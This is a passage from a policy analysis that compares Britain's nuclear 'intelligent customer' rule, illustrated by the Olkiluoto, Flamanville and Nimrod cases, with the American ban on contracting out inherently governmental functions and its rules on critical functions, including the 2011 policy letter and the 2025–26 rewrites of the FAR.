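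On this view, an intelligent customer at the top of the chain is not enough if the people pouring the concrete do not understand why the recipe matters. ONR's principles likewise require contractors' workers to understand how their task matters for safety. Finland's regulator, STUK, gradually reached a similar position. After a former worker went public in 2008 with concerns about the welding, STUK required TVO to show that TVO itself was monitoring the site's safety culture, even though the supplier managed the subcontractors.

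Expert oversight also has limits. When the manufacturer cast parts for the reactor's pressuriser, a propeller that should have circulated water in a cooling pond was not working, and it had to recast four of the five pieces. TVO, Areva and STUK had all surveyed the factory beforehand without noticing the fault.

### Flamanville 3

EDF, the company that runs France's nuclear power stations, began building its own EPR at Flamanville in Normandy in December 2007. The design relied on "break preclusion" for the pipes that carry steam to the turbine. This is an exceptionally high standard of manufacture that lets engineers treat a burst pipe as practically impossible. EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2020* acknowledges that these requirements shaped the design but were not properly carried through to the welding.

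The inspection of the finished welds was a second problem. The contractors who made the system also inspected its welds and declared each one compliant. In March 2018, EDF began its own checks before start-up, which revealed flaws the contractors had missed. ASN's *Flamanville EPR reactor* (2018), a notice from the French nuclear regulator, reports that the organisation and working conditions of the earlier inspections had harmed their quality. It also criticises EDF's "inappropriate surveillance" of those inspections.

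EDF therefore struggled both to communicate a standard to the people who had to meet it and to supervise their work. The regulator, ASN, named poor oversight as a cause of the welding problems and objected to how long EDF took to respond. Problems first emerged in July 2015, Nuclear Engineering International reported, but EDF did not tell ASN about the deviations in the steam pipes until early 2017, according to ASN's *EPR reactor information letter n 21* (2019). ASN then asked EDF to review the quality of a wider range of equipment and subcontractors. EDF's last round of checks did find the flaws before the reactor started, but by then repairs were slow and expensive.

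Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA, gave a broader explanation in his inquiry into the whole project for EDF's chairman. *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (Folz, 2019) lists a string of adverse events. Nuclear Engineering International summarised his findings as poor planning, poor coordination with suppliers, a loss of industrial expertise in France and the absence of a clear project leader. Courthouse News reported that EDF's chief executive accepted the findings.

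Flamanville is a less clear example than Olkiluoto of a buyer that contracted out too much. A French summary of Folz's report, published by UARGA, says that EDF both owned the project and directed its engineering, roles that usually belong to separate organisations. TVO had ordered a finished plant, while EDF had kept the engineering in-house, yet both struggled to control the work. The finance minister said that France was so short of skills that foreign subcontractors had to do most of the welding. A better-informed customer could have found bad welds sooner, but it could not have made up for the shortage of skilled welders.

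### How much the cases prove

ONR cites the Deepwater Horizon explosion alongside the two reactors, but the explosion adds little evidence for this rule. In 2013 Haddon-Cave counted it among accidents with organisational causes similar to the Nimrod's. However, he and ONR both mention it only in passing, and neither identifies an ability that the oil company BP lacked.

The other three cases share a weakness, which is that inquiries examined them because something had gone wrong. An investigator who looks closely at a failure will usually find contractors whom somebody should have watched more carefully. A customer with equally little expertise may have hired a conscientious contractor and received a good product, but that would not have led to an inquiry. None of the inquiries had a control group of similar projects with better-informed buyers.

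Haddon-Cave compared the loss of the Nimrod with that of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003, and found twelve organisational causes in common. One was the dangers of outsourcing, and others included staff cuts, constant reorganisation and confidence based on past success. With only two accidents and twelve shared causes, it is impossible to work out how much difference any one cause made.

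The two reactors are not independent evidence either, because both used the same new design and relied on a European industry that had built little for years. Delay is also common outside nuclear power. In *SafePhase*, a study for the Swedish regulator, Gotcheva and Oedewald (2015) note that large projects in many industries have poor records on schedule, cost and performance.

Olkiluoto allows a rough comparison between familiar and unfamiliar work. Laaksonen thought that the turbine part of the plant, which was more "business as usual", could probably have been finished close to the original schedule. The buyer and the site were the same, but the work was more familiar. This suggests that novelty explains much of the trouble. It may also suggest that a buyer's existing expertise is enough for familiar work but not for a new product, though one project is not enough to separate the two explanations.

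The cases above are failures, but the 1999 audit of British Energy found that the company had lost expertise while still running acceptably. The audit cannot show how often such a loss later causes harm.

Together, the cases are fairly good evidence that a buyer who cannot judge a contractor's work may accept something dangerous. The Nimrod is the strongest example because the inquiry traced the hazard from the contractor's unfinished analysis to the customer's signature. The cases are much weaker evidence for any estimate of how many experts a buyer needs, or how much risk each additional expert removes.

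### The case against the rule

The most practical objection is that specialists are scarce. TVO lacked people to review its digital control systems, the supplier lacked people to design them, and Laaksonen described a general shortage of competent engineers in the field. If a licensee fills its vacancies by hiring the supplier's best designers, the review improves but the design may get worse. A small industry could end up with too many of its experts reviewing designs instead of producing them.

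Checking also takes time and money. At Olkiluoto up to five organisations might examine the same component, and STUK often required work to stop until its inspectors had approved the next step. By 2011 STUK was considering fewer of these hold points for future projects, depending on how well the supplier and licensee performed. Extra layers of checking do not always add protection. The ministry and its independent adviser both approved the Nimrod safety case, but neither had read the reports properly, so their approvals added no information about the aircraft.

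World Nuclear News' *Minister calls for EDF to revive French nuclear industry* put Flamanville's expected cost at €12.4 billion in October 2019, up from €3.3 billion at the outset. The salaries of a few dozen more reviewers would be tiny by comparison. But hiring them might not have paid for itself, because weak oversight accounts for an unknown share of the overrun, and more reviewers would not have fixed the loss of skilled trades or poor project leadership.

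ONR's graded approach and its acceptance of embedded contractors make the rule cheaper to follow. Organisations are still tempted to cut spending on expertise, because they save money this year and any harm may not appear for many years, if at all. The ministry's cost-cutting before the loss of the Nimrod is a fair example.

### The 2025 review of nuclear regulation

The British government has recently given more weight to the burdens of nuclear regulation. In 2025, a taskforce it had appointed published the Nuclear Regulatory Review. According to 39 Essex Chambers, a set of barristers, the review described safety cases as increasingly long, technical and complex, and as onerous for established licensees and companies seeking a licence. It recommended simpler documents that licensees could use in practice, and earlier discussions between companies and regulators about how to achieve them.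 It also criticised the industry as too cautious about risk.

The government accepted the review's recommendations in March 2026 and promised a plan to make the handling of nuclear risk more proportionate. A new Commission for Nuclear Regulation is to bring together decisions by several regulators, but this needs legislation, and its effect on ONR's licensing role is still unclear. Until the Commission is set up, one regulator is to lead on behalf of the others. ONR has also been revising its Safety Assessment Principles, which define an intelligent customer. It consulted on the revision until September 2026 and planned to publish the final version in December. In August, the barristers judged that ONR's changes so far did not amount to a radical reset of licensing.

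Haddon-Cave had made much the same complaint about military safety cases. He said that consultants padded them to justify their invoices and give them a "thud factor", and buried the main hazards among trivial ones. He closely linked excessive length to excessive outsourcing, because people with little practical knowledge of an aircraft could still produce a great deal of paper about it. If BAE Systems had handed over a single page listing every unresolved hazard, even an overworked project team would probably have noticed that 40 percent were still open.

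39 Essex Chambers points out that even simplified safety cases will need enough technical detail to satisfy the Office for Nuclear Regulation that the licensee is managing its risks. A licensee that relies on its contractor to decide what a shorter safety case can safely leave out gives up an important part of its judgment. If regulators become more willing to accept risks that would once have stopped an application, it will matter more that the licensee itself understands those risks.

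## Functions reserved to federal employees

British regulators let a licensee contract out almost any task, as long as its own staff can judge the result. American federal agencies, by contrast, may not contract out inherently governmental functions, no matter how well their staff can check contractors' work.

### The 1998 definition

The Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998 contains the main definition of an inherently governmental function: one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. The act required agencies to list the work their employees did that private firms could do instead, so agencies needed to know which work to leave off the list.

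That phrase alone settles few cases, so the Act also refers to discretion and value judgments. An official uses discretion in applying federal authority when she decides whether a farmer had a good enough reason for missing a grant deadline. She makes a value judgment for the government when she decides whether a faster road is worth losing a wood. The Act expressly includes judgments about money and entitlements.

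Inherently governmental functions involve interpreting and carrying out the law. They may bind the United States to do something, significantly affect a private person's life, liberty or property, or give someone control over federal employees, property or funds. The Act also includes advancing the country's interests through diplomacy, military action, court proceedings and contract management.

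The definition normally excludes information-gathering, advice, and routine internal services such as mail, cafeterias and vehicle fleets. The word "normally" allows some advice to count as inherently governmental.

By 2008 the government was using several definitions of "inherently governmental function," and Congress told the White House budget office to produce a single one. In March 2009 President Barack Obama said that the line between governmental and commercial work had become blurred and that contractors might be doing work that belonged to officials. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy, which Kelman had once run, responded in 2011 with *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions*, which adopted the FAIR Act's definition for the executive branch and explained how to apply it.

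The office had received more than 30,350 comments on the draft. About 30,000 people sent a form letter urging the office to widen the definition to cover "closely associated" and "critical" functions. About 240 others sent a different form letter warning that the policy would discourage managers from using contractors. The office kept the definition, arguing that a wider ban would cut agencies off from expertise they needed, such as that of federally funded research centres.

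A few commenters proposed a "principal-agent" test, under which agencies would reserve a function if they could not control a contractor well enough to avoid serious risks. This would have brought the ban closer to the British rule, since a buyer's control over a contractor depends partly on what the buyer knows. The office rejected the idea because it expected the test to identify much the same functions and cause confusion.

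### Two tests for unlisted functions

An agency should first check whether a statute or the list attached to the policy letter names the function. If either does, the agency may not consider contracting it out. For any other function, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy provides two tests, and meeting either one makes the function inherently governmental.

Under the "nature of the function" test, work that exercises the sovereign powers of the United States is inherently governmental, however little discretion it involves. The letter's examples are arresting someone, sentencing a convicted person to prison and officially representing the country in an intergovernmental body. A contractor could not impose a sentence even if a statute fixed exactly what it must be. Some commenters doubted that the test would be very useful, because governments exercise sovereign power in so many ways,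 and the office conceded that its value "may be limited". The test is clear for police officers and judges but offers little help to an agency that pays grants or studies markets.

The "exercise of discretion" test covers more everyday work. A function meets it if the person performing it can commit the government to one course of action when others are available, and existing rules do not already constrain the choice. To count as a constraint, those rules must specify a range of acceptable decisions or conduct and subject the contractor's choices to meaningful oversight, with final approval by an agency official whenever necessary.

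Deciding which government property to sell, and on what terms, is inherently governmental, but an agency may let a contractor sell it at prices within a set range. Suppose an agency decides to sell 200 old trucks for between $8,000 and $12,000 each and reviews the sales every month. The contractor sets the price of each truck, but the agency has already decided what to sell and roughly for how much. If the agency instead told the contractor to sell whatever vehicles seemed unnecessary, the contractor would be making those decisions.

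Contractors can use a good deal of judgment without performing inherently governmental functions. According to the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, they routinely and properly decide which techniques to use, whom to consult and which conclusions to emphasise. They may develop options for an agency or carry out the option it chooses, as long as the agency decides the overall course of action and an official can override them.

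Contractors have considerable influence when they are free to emphasise some conclusions over others. A consultant who describes one option in forty pages and the alternatives in two has not committed the government to anything, but an official who relies on the report will probably choose the first option.

### When advice pre-empts the decision

The policy letter bars a contractor from performing a function if its involvement is so extensive, or its work product "so close to a final agency product", that it effectively pre-empts officials' decision-making process, discretion or authority. This can happen even when the contractor has no formal power.

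To avoid it, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy says the contract should spell out the contractor's responsibilities and the kinds of decisions it may make, and federal employees should oversee the work and give final approval where necessary. To do that, the agency needs enough trained people throughout the contract to make "independent and informed evaluations" of the contractor's work.

Officials also need time to use their authority. If deadlines or working conditions would prevent this, the agency may have to do the work itself. The letter's example is security in a volatile, dangerous place, where an official may be unable to foresee what will happen or specify how the guards should respond.

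The office explains inadequate review most clearly when it discusses prices. A federal employee must determine that a contract's price is fair and reasonable, but a contractor may draft the memorandum that supports this finding. The office says the employee's approval cannot be a "rubber stamp", meaning that the government depends completely on the contractor's superior knowledge and cannot independently evaluate the draft or consider alternatives to it.

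The 2011 guidance requires an official to understand the advice she acts on, although the statutory definition does not. If a federal agency depended on its consultants as much as the highways agency did in the bridge example, the consultancy would have pre-empted the decision, even though an official signed the order.

This standard is still looser than ONR's. An official who understood a quarter of the report might avoid complete dependence and still be unable to challenge the analysis. A rule requiring informed approval is also hard to enforce from the paperwork alone, because an official may sign a draft the same way whether or not they have studied it.

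ONR encourages licensees to manage embedded contractors much like their own employees, but a US federal agency generally may not do this. It would create a "personal services" contract, which is unlawful unless a statute authorises it, because such contracts bypass the civil service rules that require the government to hire its employees competitively. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy therefore tells agencies to consider whether the supervision they would need to keep control would break the rule on personal services, and not to contract out the function if it would.

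### The list in the Federal Acquisition Regulation

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.503 Policy* bans contracting out inherently governmental functions and gives a non-exhaustive list of 20 examples. Some, such as commanding troops and conducting foreign relations, are functions that few people would expect a government to contract out. Others are ordinary office work for which contractors already do much of the preparation.

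The table lists some of these reserved functions beside related work that the FAR or the 2011 letter allows contractors to do. Agencies must oversee much of that work more closely than other contracted work.

| Area | Reserved to federal employees | Open to contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Agency policy | Deciding the content and application of regulations | Drafting documents, analysing problems and setting out options |
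| Hiring | Interviewing candidates and selecting or rejecting them | Screening résumés under the agency's guidelines |
| Choosing a supplier | Voting on the board that selects the winner, and awarding the contract | Writing a technical evaluation and advising the board |
| Managing a contract | Accepting or rejecting the supplier's work | Collecting information and recommending a performance rating |
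| Licensing | Approving licences and inspections | Providing inspection services |

In most of these rows, the contractor prepares a decision and the official makes it. Hiring is a partial exception. Interviewing is largely information gathering, which contractors may normally do, but the FAR reserves both interviewing and the final choice for federal employees. An agency would therefore break the ban if it had an outside firm interview and rank applicants, even if an official chose freely from the ranking.

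The rules for choosing a supplier are more complicated because an agency may use one board to evaluate the bids and another to select the winner. Only federal employees may vote on the selection board. The Federal Acquisition Regulation treats voting on an evaluation board as work a contractor may sometimes do, but the 2011 letter mentions contractors on these boards only as non-voting members. A statute also generally bars agencies from hiring advisers to evaluate bids for a new contract unless the agency head finds that qualified government personnel are not readily available. The rules on evaluation matter because the scores can leave the selection board with little to decide. If one bid scores 95 and the next 70, the board would need a strong reason to choose the second.

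The list reserves the approval of licences to federal employees, but not the analysis behind it. Subject to the limit on pre-emption, a contractor could assess the risks of a proposed mine and recommend that the agency license it.

The list also overlaps with ONR's five abilities, because it reserves deciding what to buy, approving the documents that define requirements, and accepting the finished work. But the list itself sets no standard of competence for the employees who do these things.

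Several entries make exceptions for tasks that require no judgment. Only an official may approve an agency's response to a Freedom of Information Act request, unless the response is routine and involves no judgment about what to release. A contractor may collect some fees if the amounts are predetermined or easy to calculate. An agency can therefore open some reserved work to contractors by replacing judgment with fixed rules. But if a contractor also designed the formula for a fee, it would influence every later decision, even though applying the formula requires no judgment.

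### Hard cases

Under the list, only federal employees may decide the content of regulations, but contractors may help develop them. Suppose an agency plans to limit a chemical in drinking water and hires a consultancy to draft the regulation. In the easiest case, officials have already chosen the limit, the exemptions and the effective date, and the consultancy puts these choices into legal language. The officials can check the draft against their instructions, so they have clearly decided its content.

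At the other extreme, the agency simply asks the consultancy to write a rule about the chemical. The draft arrives a week before a court deadline, with one proposed limit and no alternatives. An official signs it although nobody at the agency can assess the toxicology. In practice, the consultancy has decided the content of the regulation, and the official's approval is a rubber stamp under the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's standard.

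Most real cases probably fall between these. An agency might have one toxicologist, who reads the draft, asks for the costs of two other limits and persuades the official to adopt one of them. The contractor wrote nearly every word, but the agency considered alternatives and used its own expertise to choose among them. This looks lawful, though it would look less clearly so if the toxicologist had only an afternoon for the review, or if the contractor had left out an option she did not know existed.

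A sensible reading of the warning about work "so close to a final agency product" is that a nearly finished draft calls for stronger evidence of independent review, because an official has less reason to reconsider it. A literal reading would rule out any draft good enough to adopt unchanged, which cannot be the intention, since the same letter allows contractors to draft policy documents and regulations.

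Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, only federal employees may draft congressional testimony, replies to congressional letters and responses to federal auditors. This is stricter than the rule for agency regulations, which contractors may draft even when they bind a whole industry. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's list of reserved functions gives no reason for the difference. One possible justification is that agencies use the reserved documents to explain their own conduct to their overseers, who need an account from officials rather than from a supplier with an interest in the answer.

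A contractor that screens job applications can reject people whom no official has considered. Suppose that 400 people apply for a post, a contractor passes 12 résumés to the agency, and an official interviews the 12 and chooses one. The official made the selection, but the contractor rejected the other 388 applicants, and the FAR reserves "non-selection" as well as selection. If the agency's guidelines required an engineering degree and five years' experience, the contractor had little discretion, and an official could check a sample of the rejections. If the criterion was "strong leadership potential", the contractor made a judgment about each applicant, which makes it much harder to argue that the agency had specified a range of acceptable decisions.

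The Office of Federal Procurement Policy advises agencies to handle mixed cases by dividing a function into activities. In choosing a supplier, for instance, awarding the contract is inherently governmental, while filing the documents clearly is not. This makes the rule easier to apply, but it can obscure how much influence a contractor gains by doing several tasks. A firm that researches the market, drafts the requirements and writes the technical evaluation may never perform a reserved activity, yet an official who sees only its work will have few independent grounds for disagreeing. The office partly guards against this in its letter by telling agencies to consider whether the contractor's whole role would prevent senior managers from developing options or changing course. That check applies to a proposed contract, so an agency could still miss the combined effect of several contracts,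 as Bell's group had feared.

### The written determination

Before an agency seeks bids, the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires the agency head or a "designated requirements official" to give the contracting officer a written determination that none of the functions in the contract are inherently governmental. The contracting officer is the employee with authority to sign contracts for the government. The requirements official acts for the part of the agency that needs the work.

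The determination must accompany the statement of work, which describes what the contractor will do. If the agency later changes that statement, it needs a new determination. The person making the determination should focus on how far the circumstances would restrict the discretion, responsibility or accountability of the officials who will use the contractor's work. The agency must resolve any internal disagreement about the determination under its own procedures before it invites bids.

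Under the 2011 letter, the contract file for all but smaller purchases of services should include an analysis showing that neither a statute nor the list reserves the function, that the function meets neither test, and that the contractor's role will not pre-empt senior managers. If the work is closely associated with a reserved function, or critical to the agency, the file should also show that the agency has the capacity to control it.

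The people who need the work understand it better than the contracting officer does, which is a good reason to ask them. However, they may be short of staff and eager to hire help, which gives them an interest in finding the contract lawful. A contracting officer who doubts their account of a technical project may not know enough to dispute it.

Another weakness is that the determination is made before bids arrive, when the agency can assess the planned work but not how its officials will treat the results. The FAR recognises that acceptable work may come close to being inherently governmental because of how the contractor performs it or how the government manages it. Suppose an agency hires a firm to recommend which grants to renew and plans for three specialists to review each recommendation. Two leave during the second year, and the third starts approving everything. The statement of work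 has not changed, so this rule does not require a new determination. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy does, however, ask agencies to keep reviewing what their contractors do, and to strengthen oversight or bring the work in-house if they find a violation.

### The 2025 and 2026 rewrites

The government is rewriting the FAR. In April 2025 an executive order called for a shorter regulation containing only provisions required by statute or needed for sound procurement. The FAR Council is responsible for the rewrite and consists of the procurement policy office, the Department of Defense, the General Services Administration and NASA. The council began with model text that agencies could use until it completed the formal rules, and published the part on acquisition planning on its *FAR Overhaul* website.

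The model text kept the ban, the 20 examples and the written determination, mostly in shorter wording. Schwabe's *Part 7—Acquisition Planning* (2025), a law firm's marked-up comparison of the old and new versions, shows that the agency head or designated requirements official still had to make the determination. It also shows that the example of determining agency policy, previously deciding the "content and application" of regulations, was narrowed to their application. The broader phrase "determining agency policy" remained, so contractors probably still could not decide what a regulation should contain, but the ban on doing so was no longer explicit.

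The FAR Council's proposed rule of June 2026, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), restores the word "content" and moves the policy from subpart 7.5, on acquisition planning, to a new subpart 37.3, on service contracts. The council explains that agencies cannot plan a purchase of services without first knowing which work contractors may legally do. It also says that its revisions to the service contract rules do not change policy or procedures in substance.

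The proposed text still requires a written determination whenever someone submits a statement of work to the contracting officer, but it no longer specifies who must make it. Agencies could keep the present arrangement in their own procedures or assign the task to a more junior employee. If a contractor later turned out to be making an agency's decisions, it might be harder to establish which official was responsible for preventing it.

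The new subpart also omits the old statement that the policy applies to all service contracts, though its place among the rules on service contracts suggests the same scope. The FAR Council defines a service contract as one that directly engages a contractor's time and effort and whose main purpose is to obtain services rather than a finished item. However, the proposed ban forbids agencies to award "a contract" for an inherently governmental function, without specifying a service contract. It therefore arguably also covers contracts mainly for goods, although the council does not say that it intended this.

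Other parts of the proposal put more emphasis on oversight. Contracts for recommendations, analyses or reports that can influence government decisions would require special oversight. After signing one, an agency would have to assign enough qualified employees to watch for encroachment on inherently governmental functions. It would also have to make sure documents disclosed a contractor's involvement. The 2011 letter already contains similar duties, but putting them in the FAR would give them the force of regulation. But the council also proposes to delete a separate subpart on managing service contracts, which it considers too generic.

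The 2011 letter reserves several functions that are missing from the list in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), and the June proposal would not add them. The letter's list has 24 entries because it adds combat, certain security operations, the selection of grant recipients, and most representation of the government before courts and tribunals. It also reserves the finding that a price is fair and reasonable. The office said in 2011 that it would work towards bringing the FAR into line with the letter, but the FAR's list still lacked these additions in March 2026.

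The June proposal allowed 30 days for comments. In late September 2026, the council was still issuing proposals for other parts of the FAR as part of the overhaul. Until a final rule takes effect, subpart 7.5 remains the codified version, although agencies may be following the shorter model text.

### Constitutional limits on private power

The ban on contracting out inherently governmental functions is a procurement policy. The Constitution separately limits how far the government may hand its powers to private parties. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy says that its letter on inherently governmental functions does not interpret the Constitution or any statute and gives nobody a right to sue.

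The best-known constitutional case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Company* (1936). Congress had allowed a majority of coal producers and miners to set hours and wages binding on everyone else in the industry. The Supreme Court struck down the law, objecting that it gave private people power over their competitors. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Company v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld a revised scheme in which producers could propose minimum coal prices, but a public body could approve, reject or change them.

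The Court took a similar view in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. A private company estimates how much money the fund needs, and the commission uses the estimate to set the contributions that telecommunications firms must pay. The challengers said the commission rubber-stamped the company's figures. The Court upheld the arrangement because the company only advised the commission, which kept the power to decide.

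The Constitution's Appointments Clause sets out how the government must appoint officers who exercise significant federal authority, and contracting with a company is not one of the permitted methods.

These limits and the procurement rule often lead to the same result, but the constitutional limits can apply where no contract exists, as with the coal producers. The procurement rule applies only to contracts, but it reserves some tasks, such as interviewing job applicants, that the Constitution might well allow a firm to perform. Congress can make exceptions to the procurement rule but not to the Constitution. It has made one for private firms that collect debts owed to the government.

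In the coal and telecommunications cases, the Court gave great weight to the public body's authority to overrule its private advisers. But under the 2011 letter, legal authority to reject a contractor's advice is not enough if nobody in the agency can evaluate that advice.

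## Functions that may be contracted out if enough staff remain

An agency can keep every reserved decision for its officials and still become dependent on its contractors. In its 2011 letter, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy therefore set rules for two further kinds of work, which contractors may do if the agency keeps enough capable employees. "Closely associated" functions are close to a reserved decision, such as analysing the options for a new regulation. "Critical" functions are those an agency needs to carry out its mission and stay in control of it.

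Some people who commented on the draft letter could not see the difference between closely associated work and critical work. The office replied that the two rules guard against different dangers. A contractor that does closely associated work may interfere with officials' decisions, while heavy reliance on contractors for critical work may leave the agency unable to control its own operations. For example, a firm that runs a pension agency's computers does critical work because the agency could not pay anyone without the firm, even though the firm makes no policy. A firm that suggests how to reorganise the agency's press office does closely associated work because it advises on a decision that belongs to officials, though the agency could easily do without the advice.

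### Work close to a government decision

The Office of Federal Procurement Policy gives examples of closely associated functions instead of a definition. In budgeting, a contractor may estimate a programme's workload or what it should cost, while officials set the priorities. In policymaking, a contractor may draft documents and study whether each option is feasible. It may also write the technical evaluation of rival bids, if officials have enough time and knowledge to weigh other recommendations independently. Other examples have less to do with decisions, such as constructing buildings secure against eavesdropping, or attending a conference where people might mistake the contractor for a government employee.

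Before an agency contracts out such work, it must give "special consideration" to using its own employees, though it does not have to use them. For most civilian agencies this duty comes from a 2009 appropriations act. The Department of Defense has a similar statutory duty, and must also minimise its reliance on contractors for this work as far as practicable.

An agency that hires a contractor for these functions takes on extra duties. Suppose it asks a consultancy to study higher entrance fees for national parks. The contract should limit the consultancy's discretion, for instance by having it compare fees between $20 and $40, and the agency should decide in advance how officials will review the work. The agency must assign enough qualified employees to make sure the consultancy does not end up choosing the fee. It should also check whether the consultancy has a conflict of interest, such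 as a client that owns hotels near the parks. If readers might mistake the finished study for the agency's own work, the agency must identify the consultancy. While overseeing the work, officials must not manage the consultants like employees, because that could create an unlawful personal services contract.

### Work an agency must be able to control

Critical functions are usually long-term and recurring. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy's two examples are mediation at the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, which helps settle labour disputes, and the analysis of especially burdensome tax law for the Taxpayer Advocate, an office within the tax authority that helps taxpayers. The same task may be critical in one agency and incidental in another. The mediation service exists to mediate, whereas a weather agency that occasionally hires a mediator for a staff dispute could manage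 without one.

Congress had asked for criteria to identify critical functions that only federal employees should perform. It also wanted agencies to keep "sufficient organic [in-house] expertise and technical capacity", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions*. The procurement office chose a more flexible rule, which lets contractors perform critical functions if the agency has "sufficient internal capability" to control its mission and operations and if contracting is cost-effective.

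To have that capability, an agency generally needs enough federal employees who understand its requirements, can develop alternatives, and can manage the work and answer for it. It needs the expertise to oversee its contractors. If a contractor defaults, the agency must be able to continue critical operations with its own staff, another contractor, or both.

This requirement is a much closer American counterpart to the British intelligent customer rule than the ban on contracting out inherently governmental functions is. The ban mainly determines who makes a decision, while the rule on critical functions covers what an agency's own staff must know and be able to do, as ONR's rule does for a nuclear licensee. Understanding requirements corresponds to knowing when work is needed and specifying it, managing the work corresponds to supervising and accepting it, and planning for default resembles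 the vulnerability assessment that ONR expects. If nobody on the pension agency's staff understood the computers, the agency could still comply with the ban, but it would violate the rule on critical functions.

The American rule is more demanding in one respect. ONR accepts that a licensee's staff may not be able to do a contractor's detailed analysis themselves, whereas the Office of Federal Procurement Policy expects agencies to reserve enough work for their own employees to build knowledge and skills and preserve institutional memory. This should help agencies stay able to judge a contractor's work, but the office does not say how much work to reserve.

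### Deciding how many staff are enough

Agencies decide case by case whether enough staff remain. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy tells them to consider the agency's mission, how complex the function is and how much specialised skill it needs, and what would happen if a contractor defaulted. They must also consider how strong their in-house expertise is now, and the size and ability of the workforce that manages their contracts.

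An invented example shows how these factors work together. An agency has 40 people assessing the safety of its dams, some employed by the federal government and the rest by a contractor. The contractor's staff inspect 300 dams a year and write a report on each. A federal engineer needs two days to review a report properly and has 150 days a year for reviews, so each engineer can review 75 reports a year. If the contractor went bankrupt, the federal engineers would stop reviewing and inspect the 60 most dangerous dams themselves. Each inspection would take one engineer ten days, so each could inspect 15 dams a year in the 150 days previously spent on reviews.

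| Federal employees out of 40 | Engineers among them | Reports they can review, out of 300 | Dangerous dams they can inspect after a default, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 150 | 30 |
| 12 | 8 | 300 | 60 |
| 12 | 1 | 75 | 15 |

With four federal employees, two of them engineers, the agency can review only half the reports and could inspect only half the dangerous dams if the contractor defaulted. Unless it has another firm ready to step in, its capability looks insufficient. With twelve employees, eight of them engineers, it can review every report and still have 600 engineer-days left, which it could use to inspect some dams itself every year and keep its engineers in practice.

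The agency in the last row also has twelve federal employees, but eleven of them handle invoices, schedules and contract paperwork. It is in a worse position than the agency with four federal employees, although its share of federal staff is three times as high. If federal employees had to fill at least 30 percent of the posts, this agency would pass and the one with twice as many engineers would fail.

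The right number of federal employees also depends on the work. If the 40 people took bookings for campsites, four federal employees might be plenty, because they could listen to a sample of calls and several other firms could probably take over within weeks. Even for the dams, the agency with two engineers might manage if 200 of its 300 dams were small earth banks in uninhabited areas, where a brief check of each report would be enough. Someone at the agency would still have to know enough about dams to decide which reports needed only a brief check.

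A fixed ratio would still have the advantage that an outsider could check it by counting. A case-by-case judgment is more accurate when the person making it is competent and candid, but harder to challenge when they are not.

Once an agency has enough capability, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy lets it choose who does the remaining work based on cost. An agency with too little capability should plan to hire or train people, find the money for them and decide what to do about its existing contracts. It need not take work away from the contractor. For example, the agency with two engineers could hire more reviewers and let the contractor keep inspecting. But officials may have money for contracts and no permission to create new federal posts. The office tells agencies to consider how these limits affect their ability to keep work in-house, and to act if there is a shortfall, but its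 letter does not lift the limits.

### How the British and American rules differ

The two rules aim at a similar capability but enforce it very differently.

| | British intelligent customer rule | American rule on critical functions |
|---|---|---|
| Whose expertise counts | The licensee's employees and embedded contractors | Federal employees |
| Who checks | Inspectors from ONR, a separate regulator | Mainly the agency itself |
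| What triggers action | A licence application, a planned change in staffing or structure, an inspection, or the next stage of a project | A planned contract, or the agency's own review of its existing contractors |
| What happens on failure | ONR can refuse a licence, halt a change, withhold permission or prosecute | The agency is expected to hire, train or change its contracts |

In Britain, a nuclear licensee could count a contractor's engineer towards its own expertise if the engineer had worked under the licensee's managers for ten years. An American agency could not count that engineer towards its federal expertise, and such close management might break the rule on personal services. The American approach protects the agency if the contractor withdraws its staff, but it makes scarce specialists harder to secure where federal pay or hiring limits prevent the agency from employing them.

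The difference in who checks an organisation's expertise seems more important. An American agency should record in the contract file that it can control any critical function it contracts out. Agencies with at least 100 full-time employees must also name a senior official accountable for applying the policy, and report the name to the White House budget office every year. But the agency assesses its own expertise. If its last dam engineer has left, the people who judge whether it can oversee dam inspections may not realise what they are missing. ONR's inspectors can question a licensee's staff and form their own view. Auditors can do something similar at an American agency, but usually after it has signed the contract.

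Gradual staff losses can escape the American rule, as they can the British one, because an agency does not propose a contract when it leaves a retired engineer's post empty. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy tells agencies to use inventories of service contracts when they review their contractors' work. An inventory would show that an agency was using more contractors, but not that the only employee who understood their reports had left.

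Britain's penalties are stronger partly because the two rules govern different things. ONR can keep a new reactor from starting until the licensee has enough experts. No government would readily suspend pensions until the pension agency had hired more computer specialists. An outside body could still examine an agency's capability before it signed a large contract, and could delay the contract while existing arrangements continued, but the American rule does not provide for one.

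### Is "critical" too vague?

Contractors' advocates attacked the new category as soon as it appeared. *New OMB Policy On Critical Functions Opens The Door To More Insourcing*, a commentary from the Lexington Institute, a think tank, called the definition of a critical function "so broad and vague as to be highly suspect". It predicted that officials would exploit the definition to expand their own offices, or would bring work in-house ("insource" it) simply to protect themselves from blame. It also objected that an official could argue that almost any contract was closely associated with a reserved function. The institute wanted to limit insourcing to inherently governmental functions.

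Prairie (2011), a lawyer for government contractors, was more measured in *OFPP Issues Final Guidance on the Performance of Inherently Governmental Functions*. He called the letter a good start and was relieved that the office had not widened the ban. But he thought the definitions were unclear, and feared that agencies under pressure to cut budgets would use them to remove contractors arbitrarily and claim savings that did not exist. He reported that the Professional Services Council, an industry group, similarly feared that agencies would treat the examples of closely associated work as a "do not contract" list.

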